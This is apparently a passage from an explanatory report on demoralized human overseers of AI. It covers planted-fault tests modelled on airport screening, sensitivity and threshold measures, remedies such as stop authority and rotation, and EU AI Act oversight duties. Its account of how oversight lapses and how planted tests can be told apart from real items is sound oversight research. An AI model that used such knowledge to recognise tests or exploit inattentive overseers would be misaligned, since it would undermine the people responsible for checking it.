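Leaving does much less harm at the second company because managers there don't act on most of the faults she finds. She also has the most reason to want outside pressure on those managers. If new rules made them act on half of all reports, her replacement would stop 30 faults a year, while she would stop only eight by staying under the old rules. But her resignation may not lead to new rules, and the post may stay empty for months.

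AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, is more optimistic about outside pressure. It describes six named people who raised concerns at AI and other technology companies, and says some change at the company followed in every case. All six tried internal channels first. But AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, and people whose warnings achieved nothing are less likely to become well known, a flaw shared by the study of saboteurs. Speaking out can also be expensive. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares, and a former Tesla employee won two legal cases but remained unemployed.

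The case for staying is strongest for people who check systems, have managers who act on their reports, and would be hard to replace. It is much weaker for someone like Coxon, whose departure removed no overseer and may have slightly slowed the work he thought dangerous. Robinson falls in between, because he informed the public about risks through his reports but believed the company's culture made those risks hard to reduce.

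### Principled dissent and neglect

None of these public disputes shows that anyone checked a system carelessly. An employee who signs a petition can still read every flagged conversation properly. If Rusbult and Farrell's findings apply, a manager who took critics off safety work as a precaution might lose the people who care about it most.

Managers can respond to open dissent, whether it comes from resentment or from concern for an AI's welfare. But an overseer who neglects her work lets them believe she has checked a release when she hasn't. Even if she skims because she thinks the company is reckless, she leaves the public less protected and gives the company a safety record it hasn't earned.

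Dissent could still turn into neglect if nobody responds to it. In remarks to Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among staff who accept that the race will continue. He said they put their heads down and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Such people may work very carefully for years, but they have stopped expecting to influence the company's direction, and some may eventually stop expecting their own checks to make a difference. Nobody seems to have measured whether staff who sign petitions, or who decide not to bother, find fewer faults afterwards.

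### Whether anger turns into sympathy for the AI

An overseer who resents her managers might come to see the AI as a fellow victim, especially if they overwork her and retrain it whenever it embarrasses them. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in the 1940s that people prefer their likes and dislikes to be consistent, so they tend to warm to someone in conflict with a person they dislike. But she could just as easily dislike the AI because it belongs to the company or because its mistakes take up her day.

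No study appears to have tested whether anger at managers increases sympathy for an AI. The public departures suggest the opposite, since Coxon and Benton both criticized companies for building systems that might escape human control. But people who resign over the dangers of AI were probably already more afraid of it than most. Overseers who are angry about low pay or rude managers rarely publish essays about it, and they might react differently.

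An experiment could separate sympathy for the AI from a loss of effort. Researchers would have some overseers deal with a fair manager and others with an unfair one, then ask them all to flag faults in the AI's output. A flag would lead the developer to retrain the AI for half of each group, and would only correct the output for the other half. Overseers who had stopped trying because of the unfair manager would flag fewer faults in both conditions. Those who had taken the AI's side would hold back mainly when a flag led to retraining.

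## Detecting and repairing demoralized oversight

A company can look for demoralized overseers by hiding known faults among the real items and seeing how many the overseers flag. It can't find them by counting closed items, because someone who skims every item closes as many as someone who reads them all. Researchers have tested several ways to make people check more carefully or report more, though mostly on people who don't oversee AI.

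### Planted faults at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and bombs, which almost never appear. Many airports therefore use software that adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-rays of some passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes three benefits. The added weapons make threats less rare, so screeners should miss fewer of them. They give screeners feedback, which they almost never get from real threats. They also let managers measure the hit rate, the share of added weapons that a screener flags. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

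Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for AI. A company would plant known errors in an agent's output, and an overseer who missed them would get a break, a different task or more training. The company has to make sure that nobody acts on a planted case by mistake. For example, a fake dangerous command must not be able to run, and a fake conversation about a planned shooting must not reach the police.

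Planted cases are a poor test if people can tell they are fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from one European airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, usually because the weapon seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle or was somewhere no terrorist would hide it. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags.

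Screeners at that airport flagged 88% of the planted weapons. If they caught all the unrealistic ones (34% of the total) because those looked fake, they caught only about 82% of the rest, or (88 − 34) ÷ 66. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that screeners might start looking for signs of fakery instead of weapons.

Realistic test cases may be harder to make for AI oversight, since a company can only plant faults that it has thought of. A command that deletes every file is easy to invent, but it takes an expert to write a subtle error into a 50-page report. Overseers who catch all the obvious faults may still miss the subtle ones.

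### Calculating sensitivity and threshold

To separate an overseer's sensitivity from her threshold, the company also needs her false-flag rate, the share of clean items that she flags. The standard measures of sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") and threshold (c) are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-flag rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-flag rate)].

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(2%) is −2.05. A higher d′ means the overseer is better at telling faulty items from clean ones, and a higher c means she wants more evidence before flagging an item.

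Suppose a company tests an overseer when she starts and again a year later, each time with 100 planted faults and 100 clean items.

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults flagged | 80 | 50 |
| Clean items flagged | 10 | 2 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.1 | 0 + 2.05 ≈ 2.1 |
| Threshold (c) | −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) ≈ 0.2 | −½ × (0 − 2.05) ≈ 1.0 |

The overseer seems to see faults as well as before but flag fewer of them, so more training in spotting faults would be the wrong remedy.

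That conclusion depends on the formula for d′, which assumes that faulty items vary in how suspicious they look by the same amount as clean ones. Faults often vary more, because some are glaring and others almost invisible. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this by telling 31 professional screeners to flag bags more readily than usual. The screeners' d′ fell, even though the instruction should not have changed how well they could see weapons and their eye movements suggested that it affected their decisions rather than their search.

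An alternative measure stayed constant:

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-flag rate)].

The number s is the spread of the clean items divided by the spread of the faulty ones. Sterchi and colleagues used 0.6 in this experiment, and a second experiment, with 124 screeners, suggested 0.5.

With s at 0.6, the invented overseer's sensitivity, measured as d_a, falls from about 1.95 to 1.49. If she had only become less willing to flag items, she would have caught about 65 of the 100 faults while flagging two clean items. She caught 50, so about half of the drop in faults caught came from caution and half from detecting faults less well. A steady d′ can therefore hide a decline in sensitivity when an overseer has also become more cautious. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating d_a alongside d′, with s set at 0.5.

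### How many test cases are enough

Small tests can mislead managers. An overseer who catches 16 of 20 planted faults has a hit rate of 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 58% to 92%. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%.

Suppose a company retrains anyone who catches fewer than 14 of 20 faults in a test. An overseer who catches 80% of faults on average would still fail about 9% of the time. In a team of 50 such people, four or five would fail each round through bad luck, and they could fairly complain about being retrained. With 100 test cases and the same 70% pass mark, fewer than one in 100 such people would fail.

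False flags can make the result even less certain. An overseer who flags two of 100 clean items could have a true rate of false flags from about 0.6% to 7%. This uncertainty alone means the second d′ in the example could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5.

If a reviewer reads 500 items a day and one in 100 is a planted test, she sees five tests a day and needs about a month to see 100, during which her morale could change. A company could learn sooner how a whole team is doing by combining its members' results, which would also single out fewer people. But an average can hide one person who has stopped looking.

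### Why the scores don't reveal the cause

Helplessness, deference and sympathy can each make an overseer flag fewer items and so produce the same rise in c. To distinguish them, the company could ask her to estimate the chance that each item is faulty, separately from deciding whether to flag it.

| Reason she doesn't flag | Her estimate that the item is faulty | Change that should make her flag more |
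|---|---|---|
| Helplessness | High | Managers act on her reports and tell her so |
| Deference | Low once she has seen the AI's judgement | She records her own judgement first |
| Sympathy | High | Flags no longer lead to retraining |

The estimates can mislead, because a helpless overseer may not look closely enough to form one, and someone who wants to protect the system could deliberately give a low one. A better test is to make one of these changes at a time for a randomly chosen half of the overseers. If replying to reports restores the missing flags, helplessness is a likely cause, though the replies could also have taught people what a fault looks like.

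Other records can give early warnings. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for overseers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. But an overseer might read faster because she has become more skilled. Managers should therefore use these signs to decide when to run a proper test, not as evidence of neglect.

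### How secret tests cause resentment

Testing can damage the morale it is meant to measure. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy emailed its staff about a $650 holiday bonus. The email was a test of whether they would fall for a scam, and about 500 people did. Many were angry that their employer had tricked them with a fake bonus during the pandemic, and the company apologized.

Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2023). They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance overall, and they found that it slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less intrusive. The average may not apply to planted faults, which are a particular kind of monitoring, but the result is a reason not to assume that testing people makes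 them work harder.

A company can tell overseers that it plants faults, how many it plants, and what it will do with the scores, as long as the test cases themselves are hard to recognize. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could later use such data to judge people's performance, and that people may work to improve the measure instead of the oversight. If an overseer can lose her job over a low score, she might flag almost everything, which raises her hit rate without making her better at finding faults.

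Praising an overseer for catching planted faults is no substitute for acting on the real ones she reports. If she got an immediate reply to all 20 of her test cases but none to her 20 real reports, she would know that her attention was good and still have reason to think her work was useless.

### More control over the job

Giving employees more control seems to make many of them feel better, but the effect is often small. Phyllis Moen and colleagues reported a trial with 867 information technology workers in *Does a Flexibility/Support Organizational Initiative Improve High-Tech Employees' Well-Being?* (2016). Randomly chosen teams got more say over when and where they worked, and more supportive supervisors. Over a year, this reduced burnout and distress among people who had joined the study before their company announced a merger. It had little effect on those who joined afterwards, perhaps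 because control over their hours mattered less when they feared for their jobs.

Katherine Richardson and Hannah Rothstein's 2008 review of workplace stress trials found that changes to the organization had an average benefit of only 0.14 standard deviations, which was not clearly above zero. With an effect that size, a typical person who got the change would be doing better than about 56% of those who didn't. The estimate came from only five trials, so the true effect could be considerably larger.

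Control over the machine may matter more to an overseer than control over working hours. In a 1990 study, Toby Wall and colleagues let operators at an electronics factory fix many faults in automated assembly machines instead of calling engineers. Downtime then fell on the machines that had broken down most often, and the operators were more satisfied. A later analysis suggested that the operators had learned to prevent faults. The study was small and covered one factory, but it is unusual in finding that giving operators more authority improved both morale and the running of an automated system.

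### Authority to stop the system

The best-known example of letting ordinary workers stop a system is a troubled car plant in Fremont, California. General Motors closed it in 1982 and reopened it two years later as a joint venture with Toyota. The new plant rehired many of the old workers and let them stop the assembly line by pulling a cord. Paul Adler reports in *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993) that absenteeism fell from 20–25% to 3–4%.

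The cord wasn't tested on its own, because the new managers also changed how they trained staff, organized teams and handled layoffs, and workers who had been unemployed for two years had a strong reason to turn up. There seems to be no controlled trial of whether authority to stop an AI makes its overseers more attentive.

Pulling the cord called a team leader, and the line usually stopped only if they could not fix the problem in time. Workers could therefore raise a doubtful concern with little disruption. Suppose that stopping an AI system does 10,000 points of harm and letting a serious fault continue does 100,000. An overseer should then stop the system only if she thinks the chance of a serious fault is above 10%. If she can instead hold one action for a minute, which does 100 points of harm, she should do so whenever the chance is above 0.1%.

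Authority on paper achieves little if managers punish people for mistaken stops.

### Showing people what their work achieves

Employees can become much more productive when they see who benefits from their work. Adam Grant and colleagues tested this at a university call centre that raised money for scholarships (*Impact and the Art of Motivation Maintenance*, 2007). Some callers briefly met a student who had received a scholarship. A month later, they were spending 142% more time on the phone and raising 171% more money. Callers who only read and discussed a letter from the student did not improve in the same way.

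The meeting cost almost nothing, but the experiment had only 39 callers in three groups, so the effect is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The callers were also already raising real money, and the meeting let them see what it did, but an overseer whose managers ignore her reports has no such effect to see.

A company could start more simply by replying to every report with what it did and why. Even a refusal gives the overseer information. But replies would encourage Mira, the invented reviewer, only if managers had acted on more of her reports than she thought. The statistics tutors also still doubted their own impact after their software improved.

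Feedback does not reliably improve performance. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 results in 1996 and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average. But it made performance worse in more than a third of cases, especially when it drew people's attention to themselves rather than the task. "You missed a changed payment date on page 12" should therefore help an overseer more than "You are in the bottom quarter of your team".

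### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation has encouraged people to report their own mistakes for longer than any other field. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. In most cases, someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

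In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential reporting that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most incidents they reported promptly. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers were now reporting incidents they would previously have left unreported. Reporting had also become compulsory, so the protection may not explain the whole increase.

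More reports don't necessarily make flying safer. If each of the 900 took two hours to investigate, one person would need to work on them full time for a year. Without that person, hundreds of reports would soon go unanswered, and controllers could end up more discouraged than when they filed 15.

Non-punitive reporting schemes also make error statistics harder to interpret. After the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced one for its controllers, the number of recorded errors rose by 53% between 2009 and 2010. The agency attributed this to better reporting, but its inspector general found that errors had also risen at centres where software already detected them automatically, so better reporting could not be the only cause. Using automatic detection alongside voluntary reports therefore helps show whether errors themselves have increased.

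In AI oversight, this kind of protection would mainly help managers learn about lapses that leave no trace. An overseer could admit that she had approved ten commands without reading them, and the company could then check those ten. She might still keep quiet if admitting it led to compulsory retraining, which can feel like punishment even when managers don't intend it that way.

### Shielding moderators from images

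Reviewers of violent images need more influence, but they also need protection from the images. Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan tested two measures with working moderators at Google in 2019. Showing images in black and white made the work less upsetting. Reviewers found fully blurred images harder to work with, presumably because they often had to see the detail to make a decision.

Anubrata Das and colleagues got better results in 2020 by letting people unblur images themselves. They had workers on an online job site classify images using several designs, and interactive blurring reduced the emotional impact without making the workers slower or less accurate. The workers did this only briefly, so the experiment can't show whether blurring prevents the lasting distress that full-time moderators report.

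These tools are cheap and could help people who check AI-generated images. They would do little for OpenAI's reviewers, who read conversations, or for someone worn down by quotas.

### Rotating staff

Rotating inspectors can stop them from forming corrupt arrangements. In Abbink (2004), *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, participants played a game in which one could offer a bribe and another, acting as an official, could repay it with a decision that harmed others. When players changed partners every round, total bribes were almost half as large as when they kept the same partner, and harmful decisions caused by bribery fell by two-thirds. Abbink compared the new games with data from an earlier experiment, so the two groups of players may have differed in other ways.

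Later experiments support the result, though they differ on which side changes its behaviour. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation didn't reduce how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials returned the favour less often when they dealt with strangers. German participants who played firms seem to have expected this, since they offered bribes less often and in smaller amounts.

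Rotation works in these games because a briber gets little from an official they will never meet again. An AI usually isn't trading favors with its overseer, so the experiments are more relevant to an outside tester who hopes for future work from a developer than to someone who has grown fond of a chatbot. Nobody seems to have tested whether rotation reduces sympathy for an AI.

Rotation also reduces expertise. Suppose an experienced overseer catches 80% of a system's faults, but a newcomer catches only 60% for the first three months. Overseers who change systems every year then catch 75% on average, and those who change every six months catch 70%. Annual rotation improves detection only if staying longer would make overseers miss more than five extra faults in every hundred, for example through boredom or excessive trust. A company could reduce the loss of expertise by moving one team member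 at a time, so that the others can teach the newcomer. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between doing a task with AI and doing it without, which would help them keep the skills they need to judge the AI's work.

### Changing who chooses and pays the checker

The strongest evidence that changing incentives can improve checking comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. A plant could choose a lenient auditor, and the usual fee was often too low to cover the cost of the measurements. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different scheme in a two-year trial of 473 plants, randomly assigning about half of them to it.

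| | Usual audits | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

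Plants in the new scheme also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't simply come from hiring more honest people. Someone who oversees AI badly might likewise do much better under different rules.

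Auditors knew that 20% of readings would get a second measurement, but not which ones. If an auditor falsified ten readings, and each had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that none would be checked was about 11% (0.8¹⁰). A company that plants faults could likewise tell overseers how often it does so, but not where.

Under the old system's seemingly strict rules, auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Neither rule prevented widespread false reporting while plants still chose and paid their auditors.

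The new scheme was expensive because it paid auditors nearly twice the usual fee and required repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. Higher pay alone might not stop a side payment from the plant, and repeat measurements would achieve less if lenient auditors still attracted more customers.

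A regulator could use a similar arrangement for outside evaluators of AI, with developers paying into a common fund and the regulator assigning the evaluators. It would work best where a second team can repeat the measurement, as with emissions from a chimney. This is harder when evaluators judge whether a model's behaviour is dangerous, because two teams may reasonably disagree. The auditors were also following their financial interests, and there is no sign that they were demoralized. An overseer who thinks nobody reads her reports would still need somebody to read them, even if the regulator changed who pays her.

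### Testing remedies on AI overseers

None of these trials measured whether a remedy for low morale made AI overseers miss fewer faults. A company could test this by replying to every report from a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, treating the rest as usual, and comparing how many planted faults each group catches.

Suppose replies raise the hit rate from 60% to 70%. The company would need about 350 planted faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten reviewers who each saw five a day would get through 350 in seven working days. But the company would need more reviewers than that, because two groups of ten can easily differ in skill by chance. Comparing each reviewer's score with her own earlier score would reduce this problem. The trial should also last months, since a reviewer might respond to the novelty of getting a reply and then lose interest.

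### What EU law requires of oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, hiring, education and medical devices. An AI that grades exams would usually count as high-risk, but a coding agent generally would not.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. The companies must also enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

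Organizations that use the systems have a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers the knowledge and the power to change outcomes that Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. Neither article requires planted test cases or mentions motivation, which Gaube and colleagues list among the human factors that determine whether oversight works. An organization could arguably comply by appointing a trained reviewer who has full authority to stop a system but has given up looking for reasons to do so.

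These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

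The same amendment weakened a broader duty to teach staff about AI. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains, companies now have to help their staff develop sufficient knowledge rather than ensure that they have it. But the stricter requirement for competent, trained overseers of high-risk systems remains. The amendment also requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 26. These could explain whether "necessary support" includes enough time to read, answers to reports and protection for people who stop a system by mistake.
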